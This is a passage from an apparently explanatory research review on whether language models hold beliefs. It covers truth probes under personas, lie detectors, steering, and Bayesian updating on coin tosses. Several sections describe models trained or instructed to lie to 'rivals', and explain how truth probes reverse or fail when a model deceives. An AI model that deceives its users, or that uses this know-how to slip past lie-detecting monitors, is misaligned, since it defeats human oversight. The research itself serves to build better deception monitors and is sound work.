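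For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In this case, the examples were bad medical advice. To test how firmly each model held its false claims, they also wrote a claim into its reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

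| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are only roughly comparable. The Open Character Training figure appears elsewhere in the paper as a gain relative to other false claims, and the emergent misalignment figure comes from statements that deny or praise historical atrocities.

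Backing down when challenged is also an ambiguous sign of disbelief. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a fine-tuned model playing Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether, saying he was no physicist. The model's instructions described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, so it may have backed down simply to stay in character. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models defended true claims from the era of the person they were playing 65% of the time.

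### An intermediate state

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that adopting a persona puts a model in an intermediate state between straightforward honesty and deception. They found that the model's representation of the persona's beliefs shifted slightly toward true but mostly stayed on the false side. If the model were simply lying, the representation should not have moved, and if it had fully adopted the persona's views, the representation should have moved as far as its words did. A lie detector that assumes a single fixed belief could misjudge such a model, because part of the contradiction between its statements in and out of character may reflect a real change in what it represents.

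The shift was also one-sided. Someone with a Victorian worldview would accept the aether and reject continental drift. But prompting, biographical facts and fine-tuning on in-character answers did not significantly lower the probe's scores for truths that the person would have rejected. Open Character Training did lower these scores in Llama when the researchers retrained the probe on the new model, but measurements with the original probe did not confirm the drop. The training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

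The results for other people's biographies and for rejected truths are less reliable because they come from layers around 30 in Llama. The researchers found that, at these layers, a probe trained on plain text could not tell true statements from false ones in chat format. The 0.86 advantage comes from layer 56, where the probe could tell them apart.

### A changed belief or a role

The role-play view comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). It distinguishes the simulator, meaning the language model and the procedure that picks its tokens, from the characters it produces. On this view, it is a mistake to credit a chatbot with beliefs, but a character can appear to have them. An answer that the probe scores as factual would then be one the current character would consider true.

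If a conversation changes the model's belief, the new belief should persist when the speaker changes, unless new evidence arrives. The change should depend on how convincing the claims are, even when they appear in a story. The model should produce arguments for the new belief and conclusions that follow from it. If the representation belongs to a role, it should change as soon as the role does, with or without new evidence. Explicit fiction should have little effect, because the model is writing as the author rather than playing the character. Adopting the role should change which claims are represented as false as well as which are represented as true. The activations may still encode the ordinary assistant's view, since the model can return to it.

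The stories, like the scripted argument, support the role-play view. The stability of general facts is consistent with both role-play and a change of belief, because a person who comes to believe in chakras and an actor playing that person can both know that sound needs a medium. Lampinen and colleagues also treat the similarity between replayed and live conversations as evidence for role-play. This evidence is weak, because a model with fixed weights computes the same activations from the same text whoever wrote it, so a change of belief would also look the same in replayed and live conversations.

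The results for historical personas count against a simple version of the role-play view, in which the probe tracks whatever the current character holds true. On that view, a system prompt about Darwin should have moved statements about the aether close to the true ones, but it didn't. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, where they are somebody else's claims, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because placing them in the model's own reply made no significant difference. The two studies also used different models and probes, and a long conversation in which the model keeps asserting something may make it adopt a role more fully than a description does. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

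Telling a model that its character holds a false belief does not always make the model answer accordingly. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this with documents stating that Qwen3 wrongly believes some claim. When the documents were in the prompt, Qwen3-32B agreed that Qwen3 held the belief but still answered the underlying question correctly. Training on about 20,000 such documents did make it give the false answer, more often when a system prompt called it Qwen3 than when one called it Claude. It adopted harmless errors more readily than ones that could hurt the user. This difference matters because behavioral tests generally can't distinguish believing a claim from acting as if one did. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* therefore suggests using harmful claims, on the theory that a model may refuse to pretend to believe them.

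A probe's reading may also change for reasons other than belief or role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved a premise's representation along a truth direction and found that the reading for a conclusion changed as well, which suggests that models use such directions when they reason from context. But context that should have had no bearing on the truth often changed the readings too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait such as assertiveness has different directions under different personas. If the truth direction also changes with persona, a probe fitted at the start of a conversation could later be measuring along the wrong direction.

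Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the assistant's view can persist while a model plays a role, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They prompted models to play a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 other characters with false beliefs. After each character's prompt, they inserted either the character's false answer or the true answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. A new probe ranked the true answers higher with an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B. Several older probes scored below 0.5 on the same test. The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, much like the opposite-day examples.

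Lampinen and colleagues saw the reversals in the same model, Gemma 3 27B. One probe can therefore reverse in a model where another still identifies the ordinary answer under a false persona, although the two tests used different questions and prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues asked single questions after a short description of the character and left longer conversations to future work. Applying their probe to the chakras conversation would show whether the original ranking holds there too. If it did, the model would have two conflicting representations of the same answer at once.

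The ordinary answer was harder to recover for characters from fiction. For a wizard from Harry Potter, the AUROC in Gemma 3 27B was only 0.693. The researchers suggest that training data describe such worlds in so much detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

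## Testing what a reversed truth probe measures

Dylan Jayabahu argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a truth probe scoring below 0.5 may never have measured truth. The argument depends on the labels researchers use to fit the probe, and it also applies to the reversals found in conversations.

### Allies and rivals

Jayabahu built a game in which a model should tell a secret to an ally and lie about it to a rival. In one trial, the system prompt gives the value of an access flag as 1. The user says "I am your ally" and asks for the value in code, with L for 0 and K for 1. The matching trial differs only in that "rival" replaces "ally".

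| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Expected answer | 1 | 0 |
| Expected letter | K | L |

The letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning that K means 1.

Some of the models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. Others were only told to deceive rivals. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

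On every ally trial, the true value and the expected answer are the same, so labeling the trials by either one produces identical data and therefore identical probes. Testing on more ally trials can't show which of the two a probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Only the rival trials can show this, because there the two labels are opposites.

### Why the two scores sum to one

If s⁺ is the score of a random positive case and s⁻ that of a random negative one, and ties count as half, then

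AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Switching from true value to expected answer turns every positive rival trial into a negative one and vice versa, while the probe's scores stay the same. Every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong order, so

AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(true value)

Suppose the flag is 1 on two rival trials, which score 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 on two others, which score 0.3 and 0.9. Of the four pairs with one trial from each group, only one is in the right order for truth (0.4 above 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The other three pairs are in the right order for the expected answer, so its AUROC is 0.75.

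The equation held in all 751 combinations of layer and experimental setup that Jayabahu checked. This only confirms that the code works, since the equation follows from the labels. But the equation also shows that a probe that scores 0.006 for truth on rival trials scores 0.994 for the expected answer, so a very low score is not a sign of missing information.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

The remedy is to fit the probe on ally and rival trials together, always labeled by the true value. A probe that tracked the expected answer would then get the rival trials wrong during fitting. The table compares the two probes on the same final-layer activations, taken from rival trials not used to fit either probe.

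| Model | Lies to rivals | AUROC, fitted on ally trials | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

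In the first four rows, the probe fitted on ally trials ranks the true values almost perfectly backward. Another linear probe can read them without error, so the true value is still in the activation.

The reversal appears partway through the forward pass. In the rewarded 42-layer Gemma model, the mixed probe scored 1.000 from layer 4 onward. Probes fitted on ally trials also ranked the truth correctly in the earlier layers, but in one run their score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. The same fitting procedure therefore produced probes that agreed with the truth in the middle of the network but with the expected answer near the output. Jayabahu cites a similar 2024 result by Alex Mallen and colleagues, in which middle-layer probes usually matched the correct answer while later ones sometimes matched the model's output.

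The mixed probe is not just the other probe reversed, which would rank the rival trials correctly but get the ally trials wrong. In four rewarded models, the cosine between the two probes' directions in the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, so the evidence that one direction works for both roles is incomplete.

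The last two models in the table always gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value, so they were wrong about half the time by chance. The expected answer was still the opposite of the truth, yet the probe fitted on ally trials did not reverse. This suggests that the probe reverses only when the model works out the opposite answer, not whenever the task calls for it. The models in the first two rows always gave rivals the expected answer, so the experiments can't separate the expected answer from the actual one in those rows.

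In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models where the rewarded and instructed versions both played perfectly, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on both. An early comparison in a simpler version of the game had seemed to suggest that training hides the truth in a way that instructions don't. The probe scored 0.000 on a rewarded Llama model and at least 0.985 on an instructed one, but the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time and sometimes gave allies the wrong answer.

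### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Researchers who compare prompts often fit a new probe for each one, so a difference in scores can come from the activations or from the probe. To separate the two, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, fitted a probe on ally trials under one instruction, and applied it without refitting to the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a separate probe on ally trials under each of those 14.

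The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest when the instruction told the model to lie on every rival request, with the refitted probe scoring 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials, so the usual check would not have revealed the gap.

The frozen probe, which kept the old direction, still ranked the true values almost perfectly under the stricter wording. The new wording did change the activations, more on rival trials than on ally trials from layer 16 onward, but it did not reverse this ranking. Someone who saw only the refitted scores would probably conclude instead that the wording had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

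A frozen probe can also fail where a newly fitted one succeeds. Jayabahu applied mixed probes, without refitting them, to a version of the game where the model had to infer the flag's value. Their scores fell as low as 0.282 on the rewarded Gemma model, but new probes fitted on that version reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so a new probe has to be fitted to test whether any linear direction does. A low score on either test alone does not show that a representation has disappeared.

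### Copying, computing and using the answer

The scores of 1.000 may only show that the probe can read a copy of the flag's value, which the prompt usually states and attention may have carried to the last position. Such a copy would be much less than a belief about whether the flag is set. The mixed probe was also trained on about 700 trials, compared with 350 for the other, and its data included labeled lies. The true value is decodable, but without a comparison at equal size, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Labeled lies would also be unavailable for training a monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

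The inferred version addresses the worry about copying because the prompt doesn't state the bit. For example, one prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than", so the model has to combine the rule with the comparison. In an instructed Gemma model, probes could read both the rule and the comparison perfectly at layers 8 and 16, while the mixed probe for the bit stayed near chance at those layers and scored 1.000 by layer 24. The model apparently computed the bit between layers 16 and 24, although it answered only 73% of ally trials correctly and lied on about 55% of rival trials. Three attempts to train a model to deceive consistently about an inferred bit failed, so there is no inferred-bit result to compare with the near-perfect reversal.

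The same task gives another example of ambiguous labels. If every rule in the fitting data says "more than", the bit is 1 exactly when the first quantity is larger. A probe fitted on such prompts scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule changed to "fewer than", because it had learned which quantity was larger. At layer 28, a probe fitted in the same way scored 0.939 under the changed rule, so its direction mostly agreed with the bit itself. The reversal at the earlier layers came entirely from the lack of "fewer than" rules in the fitting data, and the labels did not involve lying.

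There is also little evidence that the models use what the mixed probe reads. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the rewarded Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Jayabahu steered an instructed model at layer 32. When the true value was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged, depending on steering strength, from 36.5% to 52.4% with the mixed direction and from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-fitted direction. The ally-fitted direction therefore had more influence on the answer, although it was worse at reading the truth from rival trials. It may only have pushed the model toward saying 1, because Jayabahu added the same vector in every trial, whatever the true value.

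### What this means for reversals in conversation

The opposite-day prompts in Lampinen and colleagues' training data served the same purpose as Jayabahu's rival trials, but they separated truth from the expected answer only for those prompts. Gemma got all the chakras questions wrong after the chakras conversation, so the truth and the model's answers were again opposites, this time in a setting the training data did not cover. A probe that separates two properties in one setting can confuse them in another, as the mixed probes did when the flag's value had to be inferred.

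The opposite-day prompts also don't separate the truth from the beliefs of the character the model is playing. An assistant playing opposite day still believes the ordinary facts, since it needs them to work out what to say, so the truth and the character's beliefs give the same labels throughout the training data. They differ in the chakras conversation, where the probe may be following the character's beliefs. This is an inference from the label argument, and neither paper tests it.

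As a control, researchers could fit a probe on several conversations in which the model defends false claims about other subjects, such as astrology, and label every answer by the real facts. The data would also need true claims that the character accepts, so that the probe couldn't succeed by reversing the character's view. They would then freeze the probe and apply it to the chakras conversation. If it ranked the true answers higher, the facts would still be decodable and the reversal would be a property of the original probe. If it failed, they could fit a probe within the chakras conversation and test it on new questions about chakras. A second failure would be much better evidence that the model no longer represents the facts in a linear form.

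An easier test would be to announce opposite day within the chakras conversation. If the model stayed in character and complied, it would have to deny its claims about chakras, so the expected answers would become true while the character's view stayed false. The probe should then return to normal if it tracks the expected answer, and stay reversed if it tracks the character's view. It would be difficult to make sure that the model had not simply dropped the character.

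There is some evidence that researchers can separate a character's view from the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe to distinguish false claims that a historical figure's contemporaries believed from false claims they would have rejected. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to their truth direction. They caution that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

Von Klinski and colleagues, who also trained their probe using instructions to answer wrongly, come closest to the proposed control. They designed the probe to detect what they call default belief, the answer a model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant when it has no reason to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions that the assistant got wrong, so default belief and truth again have the same label on the remaining questions. The high scores show that the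 character has little influence on the probe, but not whether the probe detects what the assistant believes or what is true. Testing it on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate the two.

Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, doesn't solve the problem either. It looks for a direction along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get consistent, opposite readings. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of general facts correctly with an empty prompt. After the long conversations, these directions often did worse than chance even on general facts. A character's view can be just as consistent as the truth, so searching for consistency alone doesn't favor the truth.

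### Tests of the four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard applied them to the residual stream and to individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, and probes fitted on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays in a system.

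The uniformity result is the best evidence here for a shared truth direction. It also agrees with the lesson of the game, that a probe needs varied data to rule out properties that coincide with truth. But data can cover many subjects without varying the roles. A probe's training data could include geography, biology and history but no case where the true answer differs from the expected one.

The criteria alone do not rule out this confusion. On prompts that call for honest answers, a probe for the expected answer would be as accurate and coherent as a probe for the truth, and could work equally well across subjects. It might score higher on the use criterion, as the ally-fitted direction did in Jayabahu's steering experiment. The criteria are more informative when the tests include lies, roles and instructions to answer wrongly.

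Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods based on a model's internals are too fragile to settle such questions and should be grounded in behavior. The game's results partly support this argument. Two models appeared to lie half the time, and only their answers, split by the flag's true value, revealed that each was giving a constant answer. But behavior alone would not have shown that the true value could still be decoded from the internals of a model that lied on every rival trial.

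### Truth as a path through the layers

A different response to unreliable probes is to stop looking for truth in a single activation. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, classify the whole path that activations take through the network. For each token t and layer l, they compute the change

dₜ,ₗ = hₜ,ₗ₊₁ − hₜ,ₗ

Subtracting the activation before a layer from the activation after it gives what that layer's attention and MLP added to the residual stream. This removes most of what persists from layer to layer, such as the identity of the word. The researchers put these changes in order, with all the layers of the first token followed by all the layers of the second, and so on. An LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence step by step, then uses them to estimate whether the text contains a correct answer.

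Llama-3.1-8B processed questions from multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks with one candidate answer at a time, and the classifier scored each candidate. The researchers trained the classifier on one benchmark and tested it on eight others. The table shows average accuracy (%) on those eight for three of the training benchmarks. The linear probe used the middle layer. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that received the same changes without their order.

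| Training set | Linear probe | Path of changes | Path of full activations | Changes without order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 72.7 |

The path classifier transferred better than the linear probe in every row, and order helped. An LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge with only the middle layer averaged 70.4%, about the same as the linear probe, so the improvement was not just due to an LSTM being more powerful, and information from several depths seems to matter.

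The case for using changes instead of full activations is weaker. Damirchi and colleagues argue that full activations make a classifier more likely to rely on particular words. The OpenBookQA result fits this argument, but full activations did better than changes after training on ARC-Challenge. Simpler measures of the path, such as how far the activation moves at each layer, did not work consistently across benchmarks and models.

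The advantage over linear probes was also uneven. A path classifier trained on ARC-Easy chose the right ending for 95.0% of short stories in the StoryCloze benchmark, compared with 69.6% for the linear probe. But after training on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the path classifier scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 72.2% for the linear probe. The researchers describe the cases where their method did worse as marginal, which doesn't fit this 16.5-point gap.

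These results count against reading truth from one direction in one layer, but they don't solve the problem of ambiguous labels. In these benchmarks, the correct answer is also the one the model should choose, so a path classifier could learn to recognize the expected answer, just as a linear probe can. Jayabahu's game would be a good test, because probes fit only on ally trials give opposite readings at the middle and final layers. A classifier that receives every layer gets both readings, but ally trials don't indicate which one stays correct when the model lies.

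A model may also represent truth differently at different points in a text. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looked for a signal in written reasoning that shows, before the answer appears, whether it will be correct. The signal was strong but mixed up with the kind of step the model was taking, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact. The paper suggests that a linear probe works well within each kind of step but that a single probe for all of them will work less well. This signal differs from the truth of a statement, because a true sentence can be part of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

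## Measuring how evidence builds up in context

A truth probe scores a claim at one moment but doesn't measure how much contrary evidence is needed to change that score. To measure this, researchers treat a belief as a probability that evidence in the prompt raises or lowers. They can then compare a language model with an ideal observer that updates exactly as probability theory requires. Coin tosses are useful here because researchers can calculate the ideal observer's answer at every step.

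### Content and weight

Suppose two observers want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. One observer's belief amounts to 3 heads and 1 tail, the other's to 48 heads and 16 tails. Both expect heads on the next toss with a probability of 0.75. Then they watch the coin land tails sixteen times in a row:

3 / (4 + 16) = 0.15

48 / (64 + 16) = 0.60

The first observer now thinks heads is unlikely, while the second still thinks it is more likely than not. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference by separating a belief's content from its weight. The content is the belief's current prediction, which was initially 0.75 for both observers. The weight is the number of new observations the belief is worth.

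The counts in this example include each observer's starting assumptions. An observer who begins with no preference among the possible biases adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so after k heads in n real tosses, the predicted probability that the next toss is heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2). For this observer, counts of 3 heads and 1 tail come from only two real tosses, both heads.

To measure weight in a language model, Li and colleagues gave it old evidence with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They varied both proportions and fitted a line to the model's final predictions p:

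p = c + rπ + sκ

w = m · r / s

Here c is a constant, r is how strongly the prediction still depends on the old evidence, and s is how strongly it depends on the new evidence. An ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more has r = 64/82 and s = 16/82, so the weight w is 16 × 64/16 = 64, the actual number of old tosses. Because w depends on the ratio of r to s, a model that pulls all its answers toward 50% gets the same weight as one that doesn't.

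### One coin, two answers

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights. They installed a belief about the coin in six ways:

- a record of up to 64 tosses, written out in order
- a summary that gave only the number of heads and tails
- a rate stated by a source with a known track record
- an instruction to assume a certain rate
- a steering vector added to the activations for a record
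- activations copied from a long record into a short one

They then measure the model's belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the text. The estimate is the model's answer to a question, usually how many heads it expects in the next 100 tosses. For an ideal observer, both would imply the same probability.

The smaller models often didn't. The table shows how closely each readout in Llama-3.1-8B followed the proportion of heads in the evidence, where 1 means exactly and 0 means not at all.

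| Readout | Record of 64 tosses | Stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Estimate | 0.02 | 0.99 |

A record of mostly heads made the model likely to continue with heads but barely changed its estimate, while a stated rate changed its estimate but barely affected how it continued. A researcher who measured only the continuations or only the estimates would have concluded that one kind of evidence had no effect.

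Some of the gap comes from the wording of the question. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of the expected number in 100, the estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.43. The gap was also smaller in some larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate followed a record of 64 tosses almost perfectly, although the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time when asked.

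### What 64 tosses are worth

A record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should have a weight of 64. The table shows their measured weights in four of the models.

| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
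| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the record counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 on average. The error also had no consistent direction, so multiplying every weight by the same number would not correct it.

The researchers also compared records and summaries without using the fitted line. They picked ones that led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B, the two estimates moved about equally far.

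Layout also affected how much new tosses changed Llama-3.1-8B's continuation. When sixteen new tosses followed a long record on the same line, they had no effect. When they appeared on a new line with a short heading, the continuation shifted nearly twice as much as an ideal observer's prediction would.

Written reasoning largely removed these differences. Three models that reasoned before answering wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They then gave both a record and a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. When a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the wrong count it had written. Two of the three proprietary models in the study, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, but reasoning can't be switched off in the Claude model. The third, GPT-6 Sol, gave the record about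 the right weight and the summary too little.

The finding that the weight models give evidence depends on the form of both the evidence and the question is better supported than any account of how this changes with model size. Before running the three larger models on their own hardware, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. Of the 21 resulting tests, 8 succeeded, 6 failed and 7 could not be evaluated.

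### Steering that the next tosses undo

For the steering test, the researchers subtracted the average activation for records with 25% heads from the average for records with 75% heads. They added or subtracted this vector once, at the last 4 or 16 positions of a record of sixteen tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuations of the two versions differed about as much as those of real records with 75% and 25% heads, so by this measure steering had produced the belief.

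After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the difference installed by steering remained in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% of the difference between real records. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% and 43% remained, respectively. The models responded to the new tosses as strongly as they would have without steering, so they weren't ignoring the coin. A passage of similar length about a town library left the installed difference in place, which shows that the tosses, not the extra distance, undid the steering.

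In these two models, steering therefore installed the content of a belief without its weight, and only in one of the two readouts, since the models' estimates hardly changed. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, steering at sixteen positions retained 40% of the difference, compared with 29% for real records. Three-quarters of that model's layers carry a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier positions, which might help an edit survive. But the architecture may not be the reason, because Qwen3.8-27B was the only model of this type in the steering test and is larger and newer than the other two.

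Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and reconstruct the weight each time by attending to the text again. Several tests of Llama-3.1-8B fit this idea. Adding the average difference between long and short records to a short record didn't increase its weight. Copying the last few activations of a long record into a short one didn't seem to either. The researchers also stopped later positions from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses. This reduced the record's influence on the prediction to 34% of its former level and its weight to 29%, even though the model had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones and could have stored a running count there.

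These tests rule out some simple ways of storing a count, but a model could still store one in a form that a single added vector doesn't reproduce. The attention test also reduced content and weight together, so it can't show whether the model represents them separately.

### A formula for examples and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of belief, about which persona a model should adopt. The researchers asked models whether they would make various statements. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 examples answered as, say, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. The researchers also steered the activations toward or away from the persona.

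The formula they tested starts from Bayes' rule, which has a simple form for two competing hypotheses: the log of the final odds is the log of the starting odds plus the log of how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis. In their account, steering changes the starting odds and examples supply the evidence:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- o is the odds of the persona, meaning the probability of an answer that fits it divided by the probability of one that doesn't
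- b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, which is negative for a persona the model normally avoids
- m is the strength of steering, and a is how much each unit of it adds
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they provide
- α is a discount, so that α = 0 makes every example count equally and a value between 0 and 1 makes each new example count for less than the one before

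The probability of an answer that fits the persona is o / (1 + o). For illustration, suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no examples, the probability is about 2%. Sixteen examples add √16 = 4 to the log odds, which raises the probability to 50%, and 64 examples raise it to 98%. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, only four examples are needed to reach 50%. Modest steering can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed to shift a model's behavior.

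Bigelow and colleagues estimated a, b, γ and α from part of the data, then predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths they had left out. For five personas in Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. It was 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also predicted the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 50%, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the three smaller models.

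The formula fits less well under very strong steering, which pushed answers toward 50% instead of further toward the persona, even after many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers.

A close fit is good evidence that steering and examples have roughly additive effects on the log odds. It is weaker evidence that the model performs a Bayesian calculation, because any process with two additive influences and a gradual discount would produce the same curves. If each example were independent evidence, an ideal observer would also have no reason to discount the later ones. The persona tests used only examples that favored the persona, so they don't measure how well a belief produced by steering resists contrary evidence.

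### Where the two studies agree

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering caused a lasting shift, while Li and colleagues found a shift that sixteen tosses could erase. Much of the difference arises because Bigelow and colleagues kept steering while the model read the evidence, whereas Li and colleagues added their vector once, before the new tosses.

Li and colleagues also tried continuous steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, it shifted the log odds by a constant amount that new tosses didn't remove, as the formula predicts. The formula fit the other two models less well, since the shift grew with the number of new tosses in Qwen3.8-27B and appeared only after new tosses arrived in Qwen3-8B. The additive formula may therefore describe some models and tasks well but not hold in general.

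Both studies also found that additional evidence can have less and less effect. In Llama-3.1-8B's continuations, a record of 64 tosses counted as only about 17, hardly more than a record of 32 did. This too varied by model, and in Qwen3.8-27B a record of any length counted as about a third as many tosses.

Even under this formula, the current probability alone isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to more evidence. With the invented values above, 16 examples without steering and 4 examples with steering both give a probability of 50%. Sixteen more examples would raise the probability to 84% without steering and 92% with it, because the discount depends on how many examples came before.

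### Beliefs on a curved surface

The formula treats steering as movement along a straight line in activation space. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested whether beliefs lie along straight lines. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve that had produced the list. The model had inferred both the mean and the standard deviation (how widely the numbers spread around the mean).

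The researchers then recorded activations for lists with means from 300 to 700 and a fixed standard deviation of 100. The activations lay along a smooth curve, with neighboring means next to each other. When they varied the standard deviation instead, the activations formed a second curve. Activations in other Llama models and in models from two other families formed similar shapes.

A linear probe could still identify the mean with at least 87% accuracy at every layer. But a probe that separated a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate for pairs of means further along the curve. A direction that tracks a belief accurately in one range may therefore be inaccurate in another.

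Curvature matters more for steering. To move the model from a mean of 300 to 500, a researcher might find the average activations for 300 and 700 and go halfway along the straight line between them. If the path is curved, that halfway point is off the path, just as the midpoint of a straight tunnel between two cities is below the Earth's surface. When Sarfati and colleagues steered this way, the predicted mean reached 500, but the predictions spread out far more than they should have, so the method had also changed the model's uncertainty. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

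This might help explain why the persona formula works only for moderate steering, since a straight line stays close to a gentle curve only over a short distance. Neither study tests that explanation directly. The number lists are also an unusually simple case because they involve a continuous quantity and a known right answer, and it is unclear whether beliefs about ordinary facts have a similar shape.

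The same experiment shows how a belief changes when the evidence changes. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the list switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, but its predictions first became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An observer who assumed that one bell curve produced the whole list would average all the numbers and still predict a mean of about 392 after 300 of the new ones.

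The model's faster response may be reasonable, because someone who thought the source might change would also discount old numbers. When the list switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster with each switch, which suggests that it had begun to predict changes.

### Drift over longer conversations

Real conversations rarely come with a correct probability to compare against. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore measured changes in models' answers and behavior. They asked a model a question, gave it a task such as debating another model, and then asked the question again.

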